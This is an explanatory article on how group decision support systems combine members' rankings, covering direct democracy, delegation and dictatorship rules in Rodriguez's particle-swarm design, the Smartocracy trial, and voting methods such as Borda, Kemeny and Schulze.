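# Combining a group's rankings into one: direct democracy, representation and dictatorship in decision support systems

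## What does a decision support system do with a group's rankings?

A group decision support system (GDSS) combines communication, computing and decision support to help a group formulate and solve an unstructured problem, roughly one with no set procedure for reaching the answer (DeSanctis and Gallupe, 1987, *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems*). In a typical session, members type in possible solutions, discuss them on screen or aloud, and then score, rank or vote on them. The software combines their entries and displays a result. It turns many rankings into one using a rule that somebody chose beforehand, and the choice of rule can change which solution wins.

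*A DSS for Cooperative Multiple Criteria Group Decision Making* (Bui and Jarke, 1984) gives a simplified account of a real case in which two brothers ran a medium-sized furniture company whose sawmill no longer covered its costs. They considered three solutions: keep the old mill and postpone the decision, build a mill with a capacity of 300,000 cubic yards, or build one with a capacity of 500,000. They agreed on sixteen criteria, including the internal rate of return, production bottlenecks and the effect on the family. Each brother then evaluated the solutions separately. The first graded them on all sixteen criteria and ran a break-even calculation. The second thought several criteria were irrelevant, especially those related to management, and used only eight. The two new mills scored equally in his evaluation.

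The software then compared the solutions two at a time. One solution beat another for the group only if it did so on the less favourable of the brothers' evaluations and by the stricter of their standards. That test broke the second brother's tie, and the 300,000-yard mill won. If no solution had survived, the program would have identified the brother whose extreme scores prevented agreement and calculated how much he would have to concede. The two could then have talked, changed some scores and run the comparison again.

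Bui and Jarke assumed that all members of the group carry equal weight. Under their test, each member also has something close to a veto, since one person can block a solution by scoring it badly enough. They recognized this problem and suggested softening the test, for instance by averaging the two or three most extreme evaluations so that no single one decides. The two versions can produce different winners, although both treat the members equally.

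### Three stages and three rules

*Social Decision Making with Multi-Relational Networks and Grammar-Based Particle Swarms* (Rodriguez, 2006) divides this kind of group decision into three stages. The first is individual ranking, in which each person reviews the solutions and ranks them in their head, and the software records only the outcome. The second is collective ranking, in which an algorithm combines the individual rankings into one. The third is selection, which turns the collective ranking into a final decision.

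Selection is usually trivial when a group is choosing among job candidates, because the top-ranked candidate gets the job. When the solutions are numbers, the group can also average them. Suppose a collective ranking gives 0.6 of the support to a tax rate of 20 per cent and 0.4 to a rate of 30 per cent. The group could pick the top solution, 20 per cent, or take the weighted average, 24 per cent, which nobody proposed.

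In many organisations the people who rank the options do not make the selection, so their collective ranking is advice. *An Evaluation of Electronic Meeting Systems to Support Strategic Management* (Dennis, Tyran and colleagues, 1990) examines seventeen organisations that used electronic meeting systems for strategic planning, and notes that in such planning group members generally supply information to the individuals responsible for the decision. A collective ranking can also be a step in a longer discussion. *Computer-Based Systems for Cooperative Work and Group Decision Making* (Kraemer and King, 1988), a survey of the field in the United States, observes that votes mostly served to show a group where it lacked consensus, after which the members could argue the point again.

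Only the middle stage needs a rule. A profile is the complete list of individual rankings for one problem. If everyone submits the same ranking, that is the group's ranking. If the rankings differ, the profile alone does not determine a collective ranking, so somebody has to decide whose rankings count, how heavily, and how to combine them. *A Survey of Web-based Collective Decision Making Systems*, which classifies seven principal web tools, defines a collective decision making system by the mechanism that combines the input of individuals.

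A decision support system can combine a group's rankings by three kinds of rule. Direct democracy gives equal weight to everyone who submits a ranking and no weight to anyone else. Representative democracy is any rule by which some people's rankings stand in for those of others. Dictatorship always makes one fixed person's ranking the group's ranking. These names describe only how a rule weights rankings. A firm whose software adopts the chief engineer's ranking on every safety question is using a dictatorship in this sense, even if the engineer consults colleagues first. Rodriguez's design can run all three on the same stored votes, with a different algorithm for each.

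### From the decision room to the network

Most systems of the 1980s were installed in a meeting room. *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008) describes the one at the University of Minnesota, which had a horseshoe-shaped table, a terminal and keyboard for each person, and a large screen at the front for vote tallies and lists of ideas. Its software was for groups of three to sixteen. The designers of such rooms wanted to keep a few people from doing most of the talking and junior members from deferring to senior ones, mainly by having people type anonymously and vote in secret. A facilitator often ran the equipment and sometimes led the meeting as well.

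Most of the rooms for structured decision making that Kraemer and King examined followed what they call "democratic" protocols, such as one person, one vote. They attribute this mainly to the participants, who were either scientists or managers of similar rank, or representatives of groups that insisted on equal treatment, such as unions and employers in a negotiation. Nobody had compared equal weighting with the alternatives and found it better.

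Use of these systems grew slowly. In 1983 Kraemer and King looked into eight organisations said to be developing or using them, and found only two had a working system for sale. Five years later they still knew of no successful business in the field.

In *Social Decision Support Systems (SDSS)*, Turoff, Hiltz and colleagues (2002) at the New Jersey Institute of Technology proposed a system with which thousands of people could investigate a complex and disputed topic. They wanted participants to understand how their disagreements arose from different values and interests, and to move towards consensus on at least some issues, though they did not expect the system to end every dispute.

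The researchers then tested something much smaller. In *Design and evaluation of a voting tool in a collaborative environment*, Li (2003) had 187 students work in small groups, using a toolkit to gather lists of ideas and vote on them. The students liked the voting tool, but the experiment showed no major benefit for their decisions. Li suspected this was because the task was complicated and the students had too little training and motivation. The toolkit did better in ordinary courses. In *Using a Social Decision Support System Toolkit to Evaluate Achieved Course Objectives*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2003) had students use it to pool what they had learned and see how far they agreed on which topics mattered.

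Rodriguez adapted the idea of a social decision support system for use by millions of people. At that scale the number of problems grows too, and nobody can study and rank the solutions to all of them. If the software counts only the rankings it receives, anyone who skips a problem loses all influence over it. The design therefore records whom each participant trusts on which subjects, so that an absent person's weight can pass to someone they trust, which is called delegation. The paper describes a data structure and a family of algorithms but reports no trial with users, so "millions" is only the intended scale.

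### How these systems let people vote

Despite the equipment, the voting was usually simple. Li cites a survey by Fjermestad and Hiltz of about 200 controlled experiments on computer-supported groups, published up to mid-1998. Brainstorming tools appeared in 44 of the studies, voting tools in 35, and other ranking or rating tools in 20. The researchers rarely named the voting method or explained how they had used the voting tools. Li also reviewed published accounts of nine systems or proposals that involved voting, from a meeting system for the Edmonton city council to a film recommender. Only three of the papers named a method.

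*Designing a Multi-Criteria Group Support System (MCGSS) Using Internet Technology* draws on the same 1998 survey and reports that most of the studies used systems that offered simple majority voting or no voting. Some tasks asked groups to divide money among projects, which allows a limited kind of proportional vote. Four fifths of the studies used groups of ten people or fewer, and more than half lasted an hour or less.

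Majority voting is adequate for a choice between two solutions. With three or more, there may be no majority for any of them, and a tool that records only each person's favourite discards the rest of that person's ranking. An experiment that does not name its voting method cannot show whether the method helped, so this large body of work offers little guidance on which rule a group should use. *A framework for studying voting in group support systems* (Cheng and Deek, 2007) similarly concluded that people considered voting tools valuable but that theory and experiments on them were insufficient. A later journal article, *Voting tools in group decision support systems*, reports the same shortage, especially for web-based systems.

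### What people submit, and about what

A person can rank solutions by putting them in order (first A, then B, then C) or by dividing a fixed amount of support among them. In one of Rodriguez's illustrations, a voter gives 0.6 to one solution and 0.4 to another. A division carries more information than an order because it also shows how strongly the person prefers one solution to another. Someone who divides support 0.6 to 0.4 is close to undecided and someone who divides it 0.99 to 0.01 is nearly certain, yet both can have the same order. An order, possibly with ties, can be worked out from a division, but not the reverse. A rule that depends on strength of preference therefore cannot work from orders alone.

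The problems also differ in a way that affects whose rankings should count. In a value problem, such as colleagues choosing a restaurant for the annual dinner, people want different things, and no answer is correct independently of what they want. An expert problem has better and worse answers, and some people judge them more reliably than others. An example is deciding which of three repairs will stop a roof from leaking. Rain will show whether a repair worked, and a roofer is more likely than the tenants to know in advance.

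The Minnesota researchers built experimental tasks of both kinds. In their Foundation Task, a group divided a sum of money among six projects, each representing different values. There was no correct division, so the researchers measured how far the members had moved towards agreement and how satisfied they were. In the Security Measures Task, groups ranked ways to improve campus security, and the researchers compared the rankings with the opinion of campus security officers.

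That check measures agreement with experts, so if a group had found a better ranking than the officers did, the score would have counted it as an error. To find out whether a group can outdo an expert, a researcher needs an answer from another source, such as a later event or a physical measurement.

Rodriguez connects the choice of rule to whether the group faces a value problem or an expert problem. Equal votes may serve a value problem well, because everyone's wishes are equally part of the question. Their drawback on an expert problem is that they cannot give more influence to those who know more. This argument rests on the design of the rules, and Rodriguez's paper does not test it on people.

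Many real decisions mix questions of fact with questions about what people want. If the three roof repairs differ in price, the tenants have to decide how much a dry ceiling is worth to them, and the roofer has no special authority on that. The brothers' sawmill decision involved both kinds of question. A good accountant could have calculated each mill's break-even point better than either brother. But their criteria also included the prestige that came with the size of the investment, and no accountant could tell them how much to care about that. A single ranking of the three solutions combines both kinds of judgement, so when the brothers' rankings differ, the software cannot determine from them whether the brothers disagree about the facts or about what they want.

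A small profile is enough to show how much the rule matters. Nine people rank three solutions, A, B and C:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

All nine members have ranked every option, so none of them needs a representative. Four rank A first and the other five rank it last. Their votes have equal weight, but there is more than one way to count them.

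## How can the same votes yield a democratic, a representative or a dictatorial ranking?

Rodriguez's design uses a network that records who voted for what and who trusts whom. It can apply all three rules to the same stored votes because the rules differ only in the routes a person's influence can take through the network to reach a solution.

### The network of votes and trust

The software keeps a network of people, subject domains, problems and solutions, connected by labelled links. A vote link runs from a person to a solution, and its weight is the share of the person's support that the solution gets. A trust link runs from one person to another, and its weight is the truster's estimate of the probability that the other person is "good". Rodriguez lets the truster decide what "good" means. On a value problem, a good person might be someone who wants the same things as the truster, and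 on an expert problem, someone who knows more.

Trust usually depends on the subject. A tenant may trust a neighbour about roofs but not about money. Each person therefore has their own list of domains, and each of their trust links starts from one of these domains. They can also mark two of their domains as similar, so that trust in one partly carries over to the other and they don't have to enter every link twice. A group whose problems all concern one subject can leave out domains and link people directly.

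The software needs a problem's domain before it can pass on a vote, so members tag the problems. If a tenant tags the roof repair 0.6 as "building" and 0.4 as "money", that tenant's vote has a 60 per cent chance of entering the building domain and a 40 per cent chance of entering the money domain. If a tenant has not tagged the problem, the software works out a domain from other members' tags, which gives those members some say over who represents that tenant.

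### How influence moves

To compute a ranking, the software uses particles, which are markers that move along the links and carry an amount of influence that Rodriguez calls energy. The procedure has six steps:

1. The software places one particle at each person and gives it an energy of 1.
2. It finds the links that the particle may follow and picks one at random. A link with twice the weight is twice as likely to come up.
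3. It moves the particle along that link and adds the particle's remaining energy to the total of the node where it arrives.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the particle reaches a solution, has no permitted link to follow or has almost no energy left. Then it removes the particle.
5. It starts another round with new particles, and stops when a further round hardly changes the proportions between the solutions' totals.
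6. It divides each solution's total by the sum of all the solutions' totals, so that the shares add up to 1. These shares are the collective ranking.

The random choice in step 2 accounts for divided support. If someone gives 0.6 to one solution and 0.4 to another, then over 100 rounds about 60 of their particles reach the first and about 40 reach the second.

A particle also loses a fixed fraction d of its energy each time it leaves a node. After t moves its energy is

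e(t) = (1 − d)^t × e(0)

where e(0) is the starting energy of 1. With d at 0.1, a particle has 0.9 left after one move, 0.81 after two and about 0.73 after three. A vote link records what a person wants. If the particle has to go through domains and other people, the result is more of a guess about what that person would have wanted, and Rodriguez argues that it should count for less.

This argument suits value problems better than expert problems. Suppose a tenant trusts a friend about repairs, and the friend trusts a roofer. The two steps make it less certain that the roofer wants what the tenant wants, but they have little effect on whether the roofer knows which repair will last. Decay reduces the weight of the tenant's vote in both kinds of problem.

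The remaining part of the design is the grammar, which lists the types of link a particle may follow and in what order. Rodriguez's *Grammar-Based Random Walkers in Semantic Networks* (2008) gives a general definition and contrasts a particle that follows a grammar with an ordinary random walker, which can take any link that leaves its node. Grammars make the network easy to extend. A designer could add members' comments for and against each solution, as Turoff and colleagues had proposed, without changing the rankings, because none of the grammars includes links to comments.

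### Four grammars

**Direct democracy.** A particle may follow only vote links. If a person has not voted on the problem, the software removes their particle.

Under representative democracy, a particle follows a vote link if its owner has voted on the problem. Otherwise it enters one of the owner's domains, follows a trust link to someone who has voted, and then follows one of that person's vote links. If nobody the owner trusts in that domain has voted, the particle can move to a domain that the owner marked as similar. If that fails too, the software removes the particle.

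The **dynamically distributed democracy** grammar drops the condition that the trusted person must have voted. A particle that arrives at a non-voter follows that person's trust links, for as many steps as it takes to reach a voter.

*Societal-Scale Decision Making Using Social Networks*, by Rodriguez and Steinbock, introduced the many-step version and illustrates the difference between these two forms of representation with a small example. Four people hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. A and B are both at 0.8, C is at 0.5 and D at 0.9. Only C and D vote. A trusts B completely, while B gives 0.25 of their trust to C and 0.75 to D.

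If the votes of C and D count equally, the average is 0.70. With many-step delegation, A's vote goes to B, and then both A's and B's votes go to C and D. C ends up with a weight of 1.5 and D with 2.5, and the weighted average is 0.75, exactly the average of all four opinions. Under the one-step grammar, A's vote would be lost because B, the only person A trusts, did not vote. C would have a weight of 1.25 and D 1.75, for an average of about 0.73. The match at 0.75 depends on the numbers in the example. If B had trusted C more than D, delegation would have moved the result away from the average of the four opinions.

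Many-step delegation can also send a particle in circles. If two non-voters trust only each other, their particles go back and forth until their energy decays away. Rodriguez and Bollen, in *Simulating Network Influence Algorithms Using Particle-Swarms*, removed particles once their energy fell to one hundred-millionth. At a decay rate of 0.15, that takes 114 moves. If the rate were zero, the particles would never stop, so the software would need another way to detect the circle.

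**Dictatorship.** The software removes every particle that is at any person other than the dictator, so only the dictator's own particles reach the solutions.

An organisation could name the dictator itself, or it could choose one by centrality, as Rodriguez suggests. Centrality measures how important a person's position in the trust network is. The simplest measure is in-degree, the number of trust links that lead to a person. In eigenvector centrality, links count for more if they come from people who are themselves well trusted. Betweenness centrality is based on how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. These measures can pick different people, and none of them depends on whether the person has voted. In the four-person example, B receives the most trust and is the only person who lies between others. But B did not vote, so with B as dictator the software would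 remove every particle and return no ranking.

A dictator chosen in this way also depends on the group's trust. If the software repeats the calculation for each problem, members can replace the dictator by changing their trust links. The rule is strictly a dictatorship only while the dictator stays the same.

### One set of votes, four results

*Smartocracy* (Rodriguez, Steinbock and colleagues, 2007) describes a website on which members linked to people they trusted to make good decisions and voted on solutions. In one example, there are three people and three solutions, s1, s2 and s3. Person 1 divides support equally between s1 and s2. Person 2 does not vote but trusts person 1. Person 3 gives 0.1 to s2 and 0.9 to s3.

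Direct democracy counts two votes. The solutions receive totals of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and dividing by two gives shares of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. With delegation, person 1's division also counts for person 2, so the totals become 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and dividing by three gives shares of about 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30. The one-step and many-step grammars give the same result here because person 2 directly trusts someone who voted.

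The website also offered a third rule, the proxy vote, which adds weight for each trust link that leads to a voter. A link counts even if the person who made it votes, whereas under delegation it would then have no effect. Trusted voters therefore gain weight even when they are not standing in for anybody.

Adding a dictatorship with person 3 in charge gives four results from the same votes:

| Rule | s1 | s2 | s3 | Collective ranking |
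|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct democracy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | s3, s2, s1 |
| Delegation | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | s2, s1, s3 |
| Proxy vote | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | s2, s1, s3 |
| Dictatorship of person 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | s3, s2, s1 |

Person 2's trust link alone moves s3 from first place to last, even though person 2 has expressed no view on any solution and s3 has the most support among those who voted. Whether this improves the ranking depends on whether person 2 would have divided their support as person 1 did, and the stored votes contain no information about that.

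Direct democracy and the dictatorship of person 3 produce the same order. This is a coincidence. In this example, person 3 has strong views, while person 1 splits their support and so has less effect on which solution comes first. If the dictator had been chosen by in-degree, it would have been person 1, and s1 and s2 would have tied, with no support for s3.

Under the proxy vote's shares, person 1 has four times the weight of person 3. Person 2's link alone would give person 1 at most three votes: one of their own, one for the link and one that person 2 passes on. A second link, from person 3 to person 1, would supply the fourth. The other results in the table would stay the same, because the rules behind them ignore the trust links of anyone who votes.

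### Settings that can change the winner

The delegation figures in the table assume no decay. With decay, person 2's vote counts as a fraction r of an ordinary vote when it reaches a solution. Before the totals are divided, s2 has 0.5 × (1 + r) + 0.1 and s3 has 0.9, so s2 wins only if r is above 0.6.

The value of r depends on the decay rate, d, and on how the software stores trust. If trust links run directly between people, person 2's particle makes one more move than a voter's particle, and r is 1 − d. If trust links start from domains, the particle makes two more moves, first into a domain and then to person 1, and r is (1 − d)². With the same votes, the same trust and a decay rate of 0.25, s2 wins without domains, where r is 0.75, and s3 wins with domains, where r is about 0.56.

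This problem disappears if the software applies decay to each delegation, however many moves it takes. Boldi and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2011 and called it viscous democracy. As *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) explains, each delegation multiplies the vote's weight by a constant between 0 and 1. With a constant of 1, votes pass on at full weight. As the constant approaches 0, delegated votes lose their effect and the result approaches that of direct democracy.

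Decay also limits how much weight a chain of delegations can give to the person at its end. Suppose each person in a long chain trusts the next, no domains are involved, and only the last person votes. If the decay rate is d, that voter's weight is 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …, which never exceeds 1/d. At a decay rate of 0.15, the limit is about 6.7 votes, even with thousands of people in the chain.

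Two later papers reach the same kind of sum without a decay setting. In their models, people who have delegated can still vote directly on a given problem, which stops the votes behind them from moving further along the chain. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) calculates that if each person delegates with probability p, a chain of any length adds at most p/(1 − p) expected votes. This is at most one extra vote when people vote directly at least half the time, but the limit is much higher when few people do. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) gives the example of a long chain whose members each vote directly with a probability of 1 per cent, where the person at the end can expect to cast 100 votes.

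Chance can also affect the result, because the particles choose their links at random. Rodriguez and Bollen compared a particle simulation with PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them, and found that using more particles reduced the random noise. On artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, with ten particles starting at each node, the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated when the decay rate matched PageRank's damping setting.

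A high correlation across a thousand nodes does not guarantee the right order for two solutions that are close together. In the three-person example, delegation should put s2 slightly ahead of s1, but the simulation has nearly a one in four chance of putting s1 ahead after 100 rounds, and a 1 to 2 per cent chance after 1,000. The stopping test in step 5 does little to prevent this error. Because the totals accumulate, one more round after the first 100 can hardly change their proportions, even if the order is wrong.

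The software can avoid this by calculating the probabilities exactly. In the random walk rule, which *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (2023) attributes to Vincent Conitzer, an imaginary walker starts at a delegator and follows delegations until it reaches someone who votes. The probability of ending at each voter determines what fraction of the delegator's weight that voter receives. These probabilities solve a set of equations, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic for the three-person example. The same votes therefore always produce the same ranking, so a losing side gains nothing by asking for the program to be run again.

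### When the rules agree

If everyone votes, direct democracy and both forms of delegation give identical results. Every particle reaches a solution in one move, so all of them lose the same fraction of their energy, and dividing by the total cancels the loss. The results are also identical if nobody has made any trust links, because non-voters' particles then have no links to follow.

Full participation does not turn the proxy vote into direct democracy, because its trust links still add weight. A dictatorship does not become a direct democracy either, because it still ignores everyone except the dictator.

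At the other extreme, if only one person votes, direct democracy and both forms of delegation return that person's ranking. Rodriguez says that all three are then dictatorships. This is true of the result for that vote, but none of the rules has a fixed dictator, because someone else could be the only voter on the next problem.

The rules can therefore produce different results only when some members vote and others do not, and even then they may agree. Delegation changes the shares only if the non-voters' trust ends up with voters whose combined rankings differ from those of the voters as a whole. If that trust is spread evenly over all the voters, each voter's weight grows by the same proportion and the ranking does not change.

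Trust links would not help settle the nine-person example, where nobody is absent. The particle method cannot use those rankings directly, because they rank the options without dividing each person's support among them. If every particle goes to its owner's first choice, A wins with four ninths of the support. If the software also gives some support to second choices, B can overtake A.

### The Smartocracy trial

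Smartocracy grew out of Brad deGraf's funding proposal, *Augmented Democracy*, which describes a network that would decide how to give away a fund of 10,000 to 20,000 dollars. The network would start with about 100 influential people in independent media. Each would invite ten people they respected, who would invite ten more. Each participant would have one vote for every invitation they had received, and anyone who did not vote would pass their votes on to the people they had chosen. DeGraf hoped for 2,000 participants.

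The proposal's argument against equal votes is that they give the wisest member of a group no more influence than the least informed. The proposal assumes that the people who receive the most invitations are the wisest, but invitations could equally reflect fame or knowing many of the first 100 members.

Rodriguez and colleagues reported a trial with 276 members and two decisions about the website itself. In the first, 95 members voted on a name, and direct democracy, delegation and the proxy vote all selected the same one. In the second, 98 members voted on which feature to add, and delegation and the proxy vote both selected a different feature from the one direct democracy selected.

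About a third of the members voted each time, so much of the voting weight was unused and could be passed on. The choice of rule changed the result of the feature vote, so it can affect real decisions as well as constructed examples. It did not change the result of the vote on the name, as one would expect if one option was popular throughout the network. Two decisions by the same group are far too few to estimate how often the rules disagree.

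The trial also used a simpler system than the 2006 design. In August 2006 Rodriguez explained in an online discussion, *Social Decision Support System*, that Smartocracy's trust links had no weights or domains. Members could not say that they trusted one person more than another, or that they trusted one about computer science and another about something else. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether domains help direct votes to people who know the subject.

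It also cannot show which rule chose the better feature, because there was no correct answer to compare the results with, and a name for a website is largely a matter of taste. Rodriguez's standard was that delegation should reproduce the decision the group would have made if everyone had taken part. Mark, a participant in the same discussion, objected that an earlier paper had defined a "perfect" decision as the one direct democracy would reach, and asked why the group should not then simply use direct democracy. Rodriguez regretted the word "perfect" but kept the standard.

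This standard conflicts with deGraf's. If the aim is to give more influence to the wisest, the result should sometimes differ from the one full participation would produce, but any such difference is an error if the aim is to stand in for absent members. The two aims correspond roughly to expert problems and value problems. The trial's trust links served both, since members linked to people they trusted "to make good decisions".

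At least a trial could check Rodriguez's standard. The researchers would have to ask the 178 members who did not vote which feature they wanted, add their answers to the 98 votes, and see whether direct democracy among the voters or delegation had come closer to the combined result.

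## If every ranking counts equally, how should they be combined?

With only two solutions, counting every ranking equally leaves little room for disagreement about the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts any combination of votes, treats all people and both solutions alike, and lets one extra supporter break a tie. With three solutions, methods that treat everyone equally can produce different collective rankings from the same profile. In the nine-person example, where four people rank A, B, C, three rank C, B, A and two rank B, C, A, each of the three solutions comes first under some method.

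### Counting the nine rankings

Plurality counts only first choices. A has four, C has three and B has two, so the collective ranking is A, C, B. Any tool that records only each person's favourite is using plurality.

Instant runoff starts with the same count but eliminates the solution with the fewest first choices and moves those votes to each person's next choice. It repeats this until one solution has more than half the votes. B drops out with two votes. Both go to C, which then beats A five to four. If the software needs a full ranking, it can list the solutions in reverse order of elimination, which gives C, A, B.

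The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, awards points according to place. With m solutions, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last. A gets two points from each of four people, for a total of 8. B gets one point from each of seven people and two from each of the other two, for a total of 11. C gets two points from each of three people and one from each of two others, for a total of 8. B comes first, and A and C tie for second.

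Pairwise majority compares solutions two at a time, and the one that more people rank above the other wins. B and C each beat A by five to four, and B beats C by six to three. Together, these results give the ranking B, C, A, the reverse of the plurality ranking. A solution that beats every other one, as B does, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent.

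The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking that is closest to the whole profile. It measures closeness by Kendall distance, the number of pairs of solutions that two rankings put in opposite order. The distance between A, B, C and B, C, A is 2, because they disagree about A and B and about A and C but agree about B and C. The rule adds up the distances from a possible collective ranking to each individual ranking and chooses the one with the smallest total:

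| Possible collective ranking | Distance to the four (A, B, C) | Distance to the three (C, B, A) | Distance to the two (B, C, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 2 | 14 |

The Kemeny ranking is B, C, A, the same as under pairwise majority. The plurality ranking, A, C, B, has the largest total of the six possible rankings, so by this measure it is the worst summary of the nine people's rankings.

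The Schulze method also starts from pairwise majorities, but it counts indirect wins too. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C, and the path is as strong as its weakest win. Under the definition in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025), one solution ranks above another if the strongest path from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest path back. In the nine-person example, A beats neither B nor C, so no path starts from A, and no path leads from C to B. The method returns B, C, A again. Schulze's paper, *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), lists more than ten other names for it, including "beatpath method" and "path voting".

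### When majorities form a circle

Majority preferences between pairs of solutions can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Suppose one third of a group ranks A, B, C, another third ranks B, C, A, and the last third ranks C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each solution is ranked first, second and third by equal numbers of people, so a method that treats all people equally and all solutions equally has to declare a tie. Someone must then draw lots or supply a tie-breaking rule.

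When the groups differ in size, the Kemeny and Schulze methods can resolve the cycle. Suppose four people rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and two rank C > A > B. A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. The Kemeny totals are 10 for A > B > C, 12 for B > C > A, 14 for C > A > B, and at least 13 for each of the other three rankings. A > B > C wins because it has the lowest total, and it contradicts only the narrow majority for C over A.

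The Schulze method produces the same ranking by comparing paths of wins. The path from A to C runs through B, and its weaker win has six votes. The direct path from C to A has five, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B by six to five, and B ranks above C by seven to five.

With four or more solutions, the Kemeny and Schulze methods can choose different winners. Suppose D beats A by a margin of five votes, A beats B and C by nine each, B and C each beat D by three, and B beats C by one. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) shows that the Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that overrides majorities with the smallest total margin. Overriding D's win over A, a margin of five, yields the ranking A, B, C, D. Putting D first means overriding two majorities of three, a total margin of six, so Kemeny puts A first. Under Schulze, the path from D to A has a strength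 of five, while the paths from A back to D, through B or C, have a strength of three, so D comes first. Both results are valid, since the methods differ on whether two small majorities outweigh one larger one.

How often a group will encounter cycles depends on how its members' preferences arise. If every possible ranking were equally likely, cycles would become more frequent as people and solutions were added, and would be common in large groups. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's article on social choice, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Cycles cannot occur among an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the solutions form a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person has a favourite point and likes solutions less the further they are from it.

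*Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) reports a consultation in Finland in which people ranked ideas on 41 topics, and 38 of the topics had a Condorcet winner. A topic with a Condorcet winner can still have a cycle among the lower-ranked ideas, which matters if the group will use more than the top idea.

### Majority support or broad support?

Borda and pairwise majority agree on the winner in the nine-person example, but they can disagree in a group of five. If three people rank the solutions A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then pairwise majority, Kemeny and Schulze all return A, B, C. The Borda scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so Borda puts B first even though three of the five people like A best.

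The case for B is that nobody ranks it lower than second, whereas two of the five people rank A last. If the five are choosing where to hold a weekly meeting, they may well prefer a place everyone can tolerate. The case for A is that the group would choose it over B in a straight vote. C has no chance of winning, but removing it from the list changes the winner from B to A, with scores of 3 for A and 2 for B.

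The same feature gives an advantage to whoever draws up the list. It can also reward insincere ranking, since the three could have secured A by placing C above B. Arrow's theorem implies that every method except a dictatorship either has this dependence on other solutions or gives up some other basic requirement. But unlike Borda, Kemeny and Schulze always choose the solution that beats each of the others head-to-head, if there is one.

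After two centuries, specialists still disagree about whether to follow Condorcet's approach or Borda's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates the dispute with 21 voters and four candidates. C is the Condorcet winner but beats B by only one vote, 11 to 10. All 21 voters rank B above D, the weakest candidate, while only 14 rank C above D. Condorcet's approach treats C's one-vote win over B as decisive, whereas Borda's weighs it against B's larger margin over D and elects B, by 44 points to 38.

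The margin over D may reflect a strong feeling that B is better, or only D's presence on the list. We cannot tell which from a Borda score. That Borda "uses more information" is therefore a poor reason to prefer it unless the list covers the realistic solutions fairly evenly.

In political elections, the choice of method seldom changes the winner. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) describes a database of about 3,000 ranked elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia. Instant runoff and Condorcet methods chose the same winner in over 99 per cent of them, and plurality performed worst on a range of measures. These voters used instant runoff or its multi-winner version, and might have ranked candidates differently under another method. The 99 per cent figure also doesn't show how often the lower places differ, or what happens in a committee of nine, where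 one person can tip a majority.

### A fair share for minorities

Under Kemeny's rule, if more than half the group submits the same ranking, that ranking becomes the collective one and the other members' rankings have no effect. This is hard to defend when the group will use several places in the ranking. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, give the example of a university hiring committee, which needs a full ranking because it does not know who will accept an offer.

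The squared Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959 alongside his famous one, has since been revived. It squares each Kendall distance before adding them up, so being far from one person's ranking adds more to the total than being slightly away from several. In the five-person example, A, B, C is at distance 2 from two people, for a total of 2 × 4 = 8. B, A, C is at distance 1 from all five, so it wins with a lower total of 5.

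When a profile contains only two different rankings, the rule divides the disputed pairs in proportion to the size of the groups. The group of three and the group of two disagree on two pairs, A against B and A against C. Their shares are 1.2 and 0.8 pairs, which round to one each. The result ranks B above A, as the minority does, and A above C, as the majority does. Lederer and colleagues show the same effect with six hotels ranked by price and by user score. The two rankings differ on ten pairs, and when price has 70 per cent of the weight, the result follows the price ranking on seven of them. Kemeny's rule would return the price ranking unchanged.

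In the nine-person example, the squared rule gives B, A, C, with a total of 18 against 19 for B, C, A. B stays first, but A moves up from last place to second, which helps the four people who want A if B proves impossible. A proportional ranking is useful only to the extent that the group uses the places below first, so these four gain nothing if the group adopts B and discards the rest of the ranking.

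The guarantee is looser with more than two different rankings. A ranking with a share α of the weight is at most √((1 − α)/α) times the number of pairs away from the result. This bound is half of all pairs at 80 per cent and rules out nothing at 50 per cent, although Lederer and colleagues prove a stronger one for long lists. Their simulations are more encouraging. When three quarters of the rankings were clustered in one place and a quarter in another, the Kemeny results fell inside the larger cluster and the squared results fell between the two.

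*Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduces the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, which gives a stronger guarantee. The collective ranking agrees with each individual ranking on a share of pairs at least proportional to that ranking's weight. A more complicated version, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, extends this guarantee to groups of people whose rankings are similar but not identical.

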